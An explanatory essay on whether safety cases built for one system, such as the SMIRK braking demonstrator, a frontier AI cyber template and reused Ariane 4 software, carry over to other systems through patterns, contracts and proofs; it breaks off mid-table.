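# Whether assurance arguments made for one demonstration system transfer to other AI systems

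## What an assurance argument is and what it would mean to transfer it

A safety case, or assurance argument, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually prepares it before a major decision, such as putting the system into service, and a reviewer examines it before a board or regulator decides. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed after their own disasters. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them, because prescriptive rules tend to lag behind fast-changing technology. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the approach seemed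 sound, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Official definitions limit the scope of a safety case. The British defence ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as one of a safety case's four components, with objectives, arguments and evidence. In that paper, a safety case applies to an individual system, whereas a developer's safety framework covers all of its most advanced systems. Engineers write a safety case for one system, the source, so transferring it means making a further argument that it also covers another system, the target.

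*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. An argument is the rule that connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence supporting it. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. Two further parts, context and assumptions, matter a good deal for transfer. The context is the set of conditions under which a claim holds, and the assumptions are statements the safety case's author makes without supporting them.

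Engineers often draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the rules, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current version. A solid-headed arrow runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow links a claim to its context or assumptions. No claim may support itself, directly or indirectly. When two claims appear beneath a third, the author is asserting that the third is true if both of them are.

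### SMIRK, a worked example

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that brakes a car for pedestrians. The Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies built it as a demonstrator and published its code and data, along with a safety case that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar tracks objects ahead. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject physically implausible detections. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

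The safety case covers the machine-learned recognition component and not the whole car. Its top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements that the engineers allocated to it, within the stated operating conditions. Behind those requirements stands a single rule for the system: brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail through a missed pedestrian or through "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something else. In GSN the elements look like this:

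| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The component meets its allocated safety requirements in the operating conditions |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | Split the braking rule into two requirements: find pedestrians, and reject unfamiliar input |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence | Results on the verification images |
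| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes what a claim means | The description of the road, weather and traffic |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The engineers defined the allocated requirements correctly |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for accepting a step | The test strategy follows published work on testing machine learning |

The operating conditions are mild. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a clearly marked, single-lane rural road through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

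The team gathered its evidence using AMLAS, a method developed at York for assuring machine-learning components. Its six stages call for 34 artefacts, from requirements to error logs, and the central ones are test results. Engineers who had not helped train the network ran it with the anomaly detector on 208,884 images that the developers had set aside. It correctly detected pedestrians within 80 metres in 94.4 per cent of images (the required minimum was 93 per cent) and missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 3.2 per cent (the limit was 7 per cent). False detections came to 0.015 per cent of images (the limit was 0.1 per cent).

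The team then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, which together covered every pair of conditions found in the 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost full speed. That still counts as a pass because the system is required to start braking in time, not to prevent every collision, so the conclusion is narrower than the word "safe" suggests.

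All of this took place in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The pedestrians are eight figures from its catalogue, and only three of them appear in the verification images. Borg and colleagues warn that SMIRK "shall never be used in a real vehicle".

### Why developers want transfer, and why a demonstrator may mislead

Even this small case took a two-year project, and its data fill 185 gigabytes. Lee and colleagues argue that writing each safety case from scratch does not scale for AI because models change too quickly and the people who must assure them often have no training in safety cases. Many companies also build on models that an outside supplier can update without notice, so the system may change before anyone has finished reviewing its safety case. Reusing work from an earlier system would save money and might be the only way to keep up with frequent releases.

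Demonstrators are not a representative sample. Borg and colleagues say they chose ideal conditions so that they could complete the case for SMIRK, so its completeness is weak evidence that anyone could complete one for ordinary traffic. SMIRK also had more scrutiny than most products get, including two formal inspections of its specifications by reviewers from the partner organisations, and nobody had to rely on it. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, but a manufacturer selling a real braking system could not resolve liability concerns that way.

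SMIRK differs even more from the systems that now attract most attention. Habli and colleagues distinguish safety cases for models with a specific purpose from newer ones for general-purpose models, which mostly concern whether a model has dangerous abilities, in isolation from any particular deployment. SMIRK's context is one road, while a public chatbot's context includes almost anything a user might try, so a demonstrator's argument that depends on a narrow context offers little help.

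### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a team replaces SMIRK's recognition network with a newer one but keeps the same car, road and job. This is transfer to a different model. The team can keep the hazard analysis, the requirements, the description of the road and the images, but not the training log, the test results or the list of known errors, which describe the old network. Some settings that look like part of the design also depend on the old network. For example, Borg and colleagues set the confidence level at which the network reports a pedestrian to 0.448, based on that network's false detections on development images. The anomaly detector needs rechecking even if it is unchanged, because it examines the patch of the image that the recognition network marks out, and a new network will mark out different patches. The verification images counted as independent evidence because they had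 no influence on development. They lose some of that value if the team picks the new network after seeing where the old one failed on them.

Changing the system's task affects claims nearer the top of the argument. SMIRK's developers judged that a missed pedestrian could be fatal but that the hazard was highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. When the anomaly detector rejects an image, the system does nothing and leaves the driver in control. If the same component were used in a car without a driver, neither the controllability judgement nor this fallback would hold, although every test result would still be true. The team would have to redo the hazard analysis and the requirements, and justify anew the assumption that those requirements are correct. Missing the pedestrian in 3.2 per cent of close images may be tolerable in a system that backs up a human driver, but may well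 be unacceptable in one that replaces the driver.

The remaining kind of transfer keeps the model and task but changes the domain or site, say from SMIRK's simulated country road to a city street. The operating conditions, the data requirements and the claim that the test platform resembles the real one all need review, as do design choices that depend on an empty road. For example, once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object. Its developers justify this by saying that only one object ever appears. Borg and colleagues believe that the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle and that data management and deployment would change most, but they have not analysed the question systematically.

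Their own results give some reason for caution. On the verification images of the one adult male figure, a construction worker, switching on the anomaly detector raised misses from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000 images. For the businesswoman, misses rose from 74 to 87. Neither figure had appeared in the training data. The component still met its requirements overall, but one new figure from the same catalogue was enough to produce that jump, and pedestrians on a real street vary far more.

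Changing only the test environment can change the result. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran PeVi, the pedestrian-warning system whose architecture SMIRK follows, unchanged in two simulators, Pro-SiVIC and PreScan. They kept the scene, a straight road with a car and one pedestrian, as similar as they could. A search program looked for dangerous situations in each simulator, and the team replayed them in the other. In PreScan, the search found 229 scenarios where PeVi failed to detect a pedestrian in a collision or near miss, and only 78 of them remained unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 remained unsafe in PreScan. Some loss is expected because the search picked scenarios that were dangerous in the simulator where it ran, but that hardly explains why two-thirds dropped out in one direction and a tenth in the other. The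 figures come from two simulators and one very simple scene, so they do not give a general rate.

### Form, evidence and conclusion

Someone who proposes to reuse a safety case may mean reusing its form, its evidence or its conclusion. The form is the structure of the argument, which sets out how the claims depend on one another and what kind of evidence should support the most basic ones. The evidence is the record of tests, inspections and analyses. The conclusion is the judgement that the system is safe enough.

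SMIRK already depends on a reused form of argument. The York method provides argument patterns, which are skeletons with blanks to fill in, and the Swedish team adapted them. The team also adapted many of its requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings, and took the 93 per cent accuracy target from an example in the York guidance. To find out whether their network worked, the engineers still had to generate their own images and run their own tests.

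Evidence is harder to reuse, because a test result describes only the system that was tested. The claim that it also bears on another system needs its own support. Lee and colleagues illustrate reasoning by analogy with a new diagnostic tool that has the same model architecture and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface differs, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. They caution that such analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. The inference is hasty even in their example, because doctors act on what they see in the interface, so a change there could matter. If the analogy fails, the tool may still be safe, but the developer has not yet shown that it is.

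Reusing the form of an assurance argument does not justify reusing its conclusion, because the form amounts to a conditional statement: if the requirements are right, the data adequate and the test results good enough, then the component is acceptable in its context. That conditional might hold for many systems, but each would still have to meet the conditions itself. SCSC likewise says that drawing an argument in its notation, GSN, does not establish that the argument is true. SMIRK itself provides a counterexample. With the same requirements, images and test plan but no anomaly detector, its false detections rise to 0.21 per cent of images, twice the permitted rate, which makes the argument's top claim false.

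The conditional that a good score means a safe component can also fail to transfer. SMIRK's developers scored the network by how much its box around a pedestrian overlaps the true one. They decided against measures designed for pedestrian detection because they considered them needlessly complex for a road with one person on it. That reason doesn't apply on a crowded pavement, where a good score would be weaker evidence of safety even if the network scored just as well.

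## Reusing the structure of an argument

Engineers have long reused safety arguments by copying text from the last project's safety case and editing it. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, proposed replacing this habit with documented argument patterns. *Safety Case Patterns*, an undated paper by the same two York engineers, lists six problems with informal copying. Copying is haphazard, so managers cannot plan around it, and teams overlook good arguments that colleagues have already made. Teams also argue the same point in slightly different ways, and nobody records why an argument worked. The other two problems directly affect transfer. The new system's context may differ from the old one's, so an assumption can fail even though the text looks as convincing as before. And since nobody records where an argument has been reused, an engineer who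 finds a fault in one safety case cannot list the others that contain it.

### How a pattern works

A pattern is an incomplete GSN diagram with written instructions for completing it. Words in curly brackets, such as {Hazard X}, are blanks. A solid ball on an arrow marks a branch to repeat, for example once per hazard, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches. Engineers fill in the blanks, repeat and choose branches as needed, and then find support for any claims at the bottom that still lack it.

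In one simple pattern from Kelly and McDermid, the top claim is that {System X} is safe, and each safety-related function has its own branch claiming that {Function Y} is safe. The engineers must also show either that the functions are independent or that their interactions are harmless, because functions that are each safe alone, such as a car's automatic braking and automatic steering, might still interfere with each other.

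The written instructions cover the pattern's intent, when it applies, what each element does and what can go wrong. Kelly and McDermid insist on them because a bare diagram could lead to "ignorant and inappropriate use". Their fullest example deals with ALARP, the British principle that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". To fill it in, the engineers take four steps:

1. They list the hazards with their levels of risk, and define "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate".
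2. For each intolerable risk, they show that they have eliminated the hazard or brought the risk down to a lower class.
3. For each tolerable risk, they show that the hazard comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures against it, and that going further would be disproportionately expensive.
4. For each remaining hazard, they show by risk analysis that the risk is negligible.

The pattern applies only where people accept ALARP as the way to weigh risk against cost, so a company could not use it with a regulator that rejects such trade-offs. One listed pitfall is a set of definitions that leaves a gap between classes, because the argument would omit any hazard that falls into the gap.

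A documented pattern can spread its own mistakes. The ALARP instructions let the hazard log alone support the claim that no intolerable risks are present, provided that "no tolerable risks were ever present in the system", where "tolerable" should clearly be "intolerable". Example values can spread too, as SMIRK's borrowed accuracy target shows. Still, authors can correct a published pattern in one place, which is impossible once an argument has been copied into dozens of documents.

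Kelly's early patterns addressed separate parts of a safety case and did not link together. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, provides five patterns, dating from 2008 and 2009, that link into a single argument about software. They built on Weaver's catalogue, which they thought concentrated too much on known failure modes and was too rigid for novel technologies. Their argument starts from the claim that {software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}. It branches over each hazard of the system, and then over each way the software might contribute to that hazard. At each level of the design, the engineers must give direct evidence that the software meets a safety requirement, show how the next, more detailed level deals with it, or do both. They repeat this step until they have evidence for every requirement.

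This pattern assumes that someone has correctly identified all the hazards of the whole system, a task Hawkins and Kelly place outside the software argument. If a company moves the software to a different system, that assumption may become false even if the code stays the same. Hawkins and Kelly also let engineers use an assumption in place of a supporting argument, but warn that this significantly reduces assurance. Two arguments built from the same pattern can therefore look similar but justify very different degrees of confidence.

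### What a computer can check

Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report, turned the filling-in of patterns into mathematics so that software could do it. Each blank in their account has a type, such as "requirement", and each choice or repeat has a permitted range from L to H. Four operations turn a pattern into an argument:

- replace a blank with a value of the right type;
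- pick between L and H of the available options;
- replace a repeated branch with n copies of it, where L ≤ n ≤ H;
- unroll a loop by adding another copy of its contents.

P ⊑ A means that some sequence of these operations turns the pattern P into the finished argument A. The meaning of the pattern is the set of all arguments it can produce, ⟦P⟧ = {A : P ⊑ A}.

The program reads its data from a table. For a pattern that runs from a system to its hazards and from each hazard to its causes, the table might list one system, two hazards, two causes of the first hazard and three of the second. The program would then produce eight linked claims, each attached to the right parent. Denney and Pai state a theorem, and sketch its proof, that the output is a correctly formed part of an argument in ⟦P⟧ if every loop in the pattern has an exit, the pattern meets two further structural conditions, and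 the table fits the pattern. If the table is also complete, the output is a whole argument in ⟦P⟧.

The theorem establishes only that the argument is "correctly formed." The program can check that an entry in a requirement blank is a requirement, but not that it is the right requirement or that the system meets it. A developer could replace the source system's table with the target system's and automatically get a correctly formed diagram that contains many false claims.

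### Patterns for AI

Habli and colleagues designed the BIG argument as a set of modules, each with its own pattern. An ethics argument at the top rests on one or more system arguments, and each of those rests on arguments about the AI models inside the system. For a model with one specific purpose, the pattern comes from AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers used. For a general-purpose model, the pattern repeats a branch for each worrying capability, where the developer argues either that the model is unable to cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk that it will. The developer also has to define "unacceptable". A hospital could not rely on the model argument alone, because the operating context is described in the system argument above it.

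In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a template framework that draws on a review of 112 studies. It offers four patterns, for systems whose hazards emerge only during testing, systems with no correct answers to test against, systems that change continually, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. The review also found that studies often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without explaining how the baseline had been assured or how much worse would be too much. Lee and colleagues say that a developer can reuse a module for another system by replacing "only the specific claim instantiation and evidence artefacts". The word "only" is misleading because those parts determine whether the target system is safe.

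The most detailed argument pattern for a frontier risk concerns cyberattacks. It appears in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The template uses an inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues summarise as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers at the time were mostly relying on it already, often without stating it.

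The argument starts with a broad claim and ends with test scores. The developer first divides cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the template's main example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert match a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker, at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for real attacks, and measures performance on them in one or more test settings.

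Two kinds of reasoning connect these levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about real attacks with one about the proxy tasks. Each relies on a side-claim, such as the claim that the list of risk models is complete enough or that the tasks represent real attacks. The template also has places for defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would break a step, such as evidence that the testers had not brought out the model's full ability.

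### One inability argument, filled in twice

Suppose a developer has completed this template for model A and wants to reuse it for model B, which is more capable. The figures here are invented. Without AI, cybersecurity apprentices solve 40 of 100 tasks in finding flaws and 30 of 100 in exploiting them. The developer then gives the same tasks to non-experts who have the model's help.

| Line of the argument | Source model A | Target model B | Status for B |
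|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Supported | No longer supported | Needs new evidence |
| Cyber risk consists of conventional and novel attacks | Accepted | Accepted | Unchanged |
| The risk models include the easiest routes to serious harm | Experts reviewed the list with A in mind | Experts must review it again | Needs new evidence |
| The developer would detect novel attacks and respond effectively | The plan covers A's release | The plan must cover B's users and tools | Needs new evidence |
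| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding or exploiting flaws | Supported | Contradicted by the flaw-finding result | False |
| Apprentices solve 40 finding tasks and 30 exploiting tasks | Measured | Same figures | Unchanged |
| Non-experts with the model solve no more finding tasks than apprentices | True: 22 | 61 | False |
| Non-experts with the model solve no more exploiting tasks than apprentices | True: 9 | True: 27 | Needs new evidence, here supplied |

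The apprentices' scores are the only test results that carry over, because they describe people rather than either model. The division of cyber risk also carries over, because it is true of any model. The other six of the eight lines would have needed new evidence even if non-experts using B had solved only 35 of the finding tasks, in which case no line would have become false.

If one claim about test results is false for B, the claim above it is false too, provided the tasks still measure real ability when people use B, which the developer would have to check. The top claim, that B is acceptably safe, could still be true if safeguards stop attackers from using B's abilities, but the developer could no longer argue that B is safe because it lacks those abilities.

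Losing that one line affects more of the argument than the table shows. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. A's developer could therefore skip testing harder attacks. Once B has reached apprentice level, its developer can no longer skip those tests and has to assess how much B could help more skilled attackers. The developer would also switch from the "unable" branch of the BIG pattern to the "controlled" branch. The new diagram would be as valid as the old one, but A's low scores would not support any of the claims about controls.

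### The criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) argues that this family of arguments has drifted from the practice it borrows from. In the paper's view, a safety case should begin with development and last until the system is retired, and hazard analysis should shape the design along the way. Frontier AI safety cases mostly come at the end, to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that its developer tested it and found nothing dangerous enough to prevent release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

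They also object to limiting safety cases to catastrophes. They point out that a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system, even if the damage falls short of billions of dollars. Their broadest point is that the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which advocates of frontier safety cases cite as precedent, doesn't support a practice that leaves out those industries' methods.

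One criticism of the cyber template is that it gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. The evidence is that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case and respond. This shows that the developer would probably notice a novel attack, but not that the first one would do little harm. The gap is widest for models that anyone can download, since Goemans and colleagues themselves note that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline.

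Goemans and colleagues have a good answer to part of this objection. They restrict their template to deployment decisions, say that earlier decisions matter too, and offer it as a building block for a fuller safety case, which they did not think feasible in 2024. They could add that an inability argument depends less on a model's history than other safety arguments do. If a model cannot help with an attack, the reason it cannot makes no difference to that risk. A record of careful design would also reveal little about what a large model can do because, as Lee and colleagues observe, developers discover its capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand.

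This answer is convincing for model A but not for model B. Once a developer relies on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness, how the developer trained the model and built the safeguards becomes part of the evidence. The criticism is therefore strongest for capable models, where the inability template no longer works. Following the advice would probably leave less evidence to reuse, since each model has its own development history. Feakins and colleagues still say that the existing work's testing methods could form an important part of evaluating frontier AI.

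### Whether patterns improve safety cases

There is little evidence that the structure of an assurance argument transfers from one system to another. Kelly and McDermid base their case on their experience of informal reuse, and their ALARP pattern lists one known use, an industrial press, with "TBD" under examples. Hawkins and Kelly say that case studies have highlighted the benefits of their catalogue, but they designed it themselves. Habli and colleagues write that argument patterns for frontier models have not yet been independently scrutinized. A persuasive test would have some teams write safety cases with a pattern and others without one, then have independent reviewers count the serious flaws in each.

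The claimed benefits of patterns are still plausible. A pattern can remind its users of a step they would otherwise forget, such as checking how functions interact, and reviewers who know the pattern can see more quickly what is missing. But a pattern may also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking.

The case study Lee and colleagues use to illustrate their framework gives some grounds for that worry. In a government pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o model replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Since nobody knows the correct score, the team used the pattern for systems without correct answers and claimed that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8 per cent, a difference of less than one bid. Agreement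 is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because an AI reviewer that shared its human partner's mistakes would score well.

The team also made a mistake in filling in the pattern, which compares the difference between the new and old systems with a margin that the developer sets in advance. The difference was −0.2 percentage points, but the team entered the new system's own rate, 2.8 per cent, and compared that with a margin of 5 per cent. The result passes either way, but a margin of 5 percentage points, if applied to the difference, would have let inconsistency rise from 3 to 8 per cent and still count as "no worse". The kind of check that Denney and Pai describe would not have caught the mistake if the blank's type were "percentage", because both numbers are percentages.

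## Carrying over components and proofs with their assumptions

Engineers who fill in an argument pattern must still gather their own evidence. If they reuse a component, such as a sensor unit or an operating system, they would like to reuse its developer's evidence too. In *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) cite estimates that verifying safety-critical software costs more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical applications. They propose attaching a contract to the component that states its guarantees and the assumptions about its surroundings on which those guarantees depend.

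### How a contract works

A component's contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. The developer shows that G holds whenever A does. Engineers who install the component in a new system must show that A holds there before relying on G. If A fails, the component may still work, but the contract gives no reason to expect it to.

*Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2018) expresses this with sets. Let ⟦A⟧ be every behaviour of the surroundings that the assumption allows, and let E be every behaviour that a particular system's surroundings can produce. The contract applies if E ⊆ ⟦A⟧, meaning that the surroundings never do anything the assumption rules out. A failure-free record in the source system is at best evidence about that system's E. The target system has its own E, which engineers must check against ⟦A⟧ unless they can show that it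 lies inside the source's E.

Engineers can also chain contracts, so that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. For the whole system to have a contract, each component's assumptions must follow from the other components' guarantees or the system's own assumptions. The components' guarantees must also together imply the system's guarantee.

Both papers use the example of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a lifting arm. One component moves the arm automatically to a set position, and its developers built it without a particular vehicle in mind. The main hazard is unintended arm movement, since small loaders also work near pedestrians. The component sends a wrong command if it receives a wrong arm angle or target position, so its contract guarantees a correct value only if both inputs are correct. The loader meets the assumption about the angle with two sensors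 and a monitor that compares their readings, and the assumption about the position with a code that detects accidental changes to stored data. The loader's safety case can then reuse the component's failure analysis and the accompanying argument fragment, but it needs a new argument that the monitor and the code work.

Šljivo and colleagues call a contract "strong" if every system that uses the component must meet its assumptions, and "weak" if it offers an extra guarantee only to systems that meet further assumptions. In the 2018 study, the arm component has four weak contracts, which reflect two features of the vehicle. The speed sensor must be correct if the vehicle can drive faster than the limit for moving the arm, and the stored target position must be correct if the operator can change it. The loader can reach 70 km/h, may move its arm only up to 20 km/h, and has a fixed target position.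 The software therefore selected the one contract that requires a correct speed reading and nothing about the position, and left the evidence for the other three out of the safety case.

Completeness is harder. The component has five inputs, and its developers considered three kinds of failure on four of them and two kinds on the fifth. Each input can also have no failure, so there are 4⁴ × 3 = 768 combinations. Considering all six kinds of failure on every input would give 7⁵ = 16,807. Analysts therefore leave some failures out, and a strong contract records which ones they considered. If a new vehicle can produce a failure outside that list, its engineers must extend the analysis or add a wrapper, software that catches the failure before it reaches the component.

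Šljivo and colleagues warn that wrongly reusing evidence is a major risk because it creates false confidence. Their study shows that contracts can organise reuse, but it provides weaker evidence that the contracts were correct. They had no access to the loader's code, so they could not fully establish that their failure rules were correct and complete.

### Components built for an unknown system

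The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, calls a component like this a "safety element out of context". The supplier does not know which vehicle will use the component, so it assumes a context and some safety requirements, develops the component to suit them, and hands over the assumptions along with the evidence. Safety work can therefore begin before the vehicle exists, but the carmaker has to finish it by checking the assumptions against the real vehicle.

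The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 divides safety cases more finely, into those for a generic product, a generic application and a specific application. A generic product might be a computer for controlling signals on any railway. A generic application might be that computer adapted to one country's signalling rules. A specific application is a single installation, such as one station with its own track layout. Each safety case sets conditions of use that the next must meet. A supplier can reuse the product's safety case at hundreds of stations, but no station can rely on it alone. AI developers could also write arguments for generic applications. An argument covering any hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes, for example, would spare each hospital some work, but each would still have to check its own staff, software and records.

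Even a complete, certified product can have this problem. *Transferable Safety* (Fenn, 2013), a presentation from the defence company BAE Systems, gives the example of American-certified aircraft for use in the UK, where directly transferring the existing safety certification was not acceptable. Fenn names no aircraft, but she attributes the general difficulty to context. She adds that addressing safety can cost more than a company saves by buying something ready-made.

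The context of an assurance argument includes regulations. Fenn compares military and civil aviation standards, which are broadly similar. Both require engineers to identify how unexpected behaviour could cause harm, rate its severity, find ways to make it less likely, and decide how much assurance those measures need. Under the British military standard, 00-56, engineers assess every sequence of events that could lead to an accident. They may take credit for conditions that stop a hazard from becoming an accident, and they assign assurance only to the functions that reduce the risk. Under the civil standard, ARP 4754A, only independent systems can lower the required assurance, which applies to the whole unit. A civil supplier may therefore have moderate evidence about an entire navigation unit when a military customer wants strong evidence about one function inside it.

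Other parts of the context go unrecorded because the original designers thought them too obvious to mention. Fenn asks what evidence would remain valid if a new version of an aircraft needed exactly the same software behaviour but used a different compiler, a faster processor or a different way of scheduling tasks. Reviews of the source code should remain valid with a new compiler, but tests of the compiled program would need repeating. A faster processor would invalidate timing measurements, and a new schedule could let tasks interact in an order that nobody had tested. Designers could list every such detail, but Fenn suspects that too much contextual information might be as bad as too little.

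### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4.

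Part of this software aligns the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a side effect of a feature that let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

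While it ran, the alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. Written as a contract, this would be:

- **Assumption:** the horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit range for as long as the alignment software runs.
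- **Guarantee:** the conversion succeeds, and the unit keeps sending correct data.

Ariane 4's flight path kept the value safely within range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit. The processor reported an error and shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

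Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against any trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody could notice the mismatch by reading it.

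The decision to shut down the processor depended on another hidden assumption. The designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which would rarely affect both units at once, but a software fault affects every copy that receives the same input.

The testers missed the problem because they followed the specification. They tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight control system, a software model replaced the real unit, partly because the project considered the unit already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

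It also said that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. This might well have saved the rocket, but engineers can only write down the assumptions they notice. The engineers who left the conversion unprotected had not fully understood what values the variable could reach after lift-off. Testing the old unit under the new rocket's conditions would have revealed the fault even without that understanding, so such tests are worth running however complete a contract looks.

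### Proofs and the HACMS programme

A mathematical proof is the strictest kind of contract. It shows that G follows from A in every case, including those no tester would think of, but it does not show that A is true.

One of the best-known examples is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that its 10,000 lines of code took about two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The proof, which is about 480,000 lines long and checked by computer, shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The developers also proved that engineers can configure the kernel to keep programs in separate partitions, where they cannot interfere with one another. Since these guarantees do not depend on the other programs behaving well, seL4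 is a good candidate for reuse.

CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine code, shows how a proof can fail through its assumptions. Its developer proved that the translation preserves a program's meaning. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported finding 325 bugs in compilers, including CompCert, by stress-testing them with random inputs. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In the part the proof covered, about six processor-years of testing found none of the errors that had turned up in every other compiler.

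HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used such proofs to protect vehicles from hackers. It began by giving professional testers six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and they found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They even took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, writing many parts in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. With the help of contracts between components, they proved that the new quadcopter:

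- is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks;
- drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

That last guarantee does not cover jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The testers got another six weeks with full access to the code and design documents, and this time they could not break in.

The next target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Before the transfer, the team redesigned the quadcopter to resemble the helicopter, with one computer for flight control and another for communications and flight plans. They installed seL4 on the second computer. One partition held the security-critical code, and the other held an unverified Linux system running a camera application. Boeing's researchers configured the helicopter's software similarly. This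 time the testers also started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. After six weeks, they had not broken out of it or disrupted either vehicle. In one test, they attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying, which destroyed the camera application but left every flight-critical function working. In the helicopter's test flight, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

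Fisher and colleagues do not list the proofs the team redid for the helicopter, but what each guarantee covers gives a good idea of how far it could carry over.

| Guarantee | What another aircraft could reuse | What its engineers must still show |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 meets its specification | The proof, if the kernel is unchanged | The proof covers their processor, and their partitions are correct |
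| Ivory code is memory-safe | The language and its tools | Code in other languages is safe or isolated |
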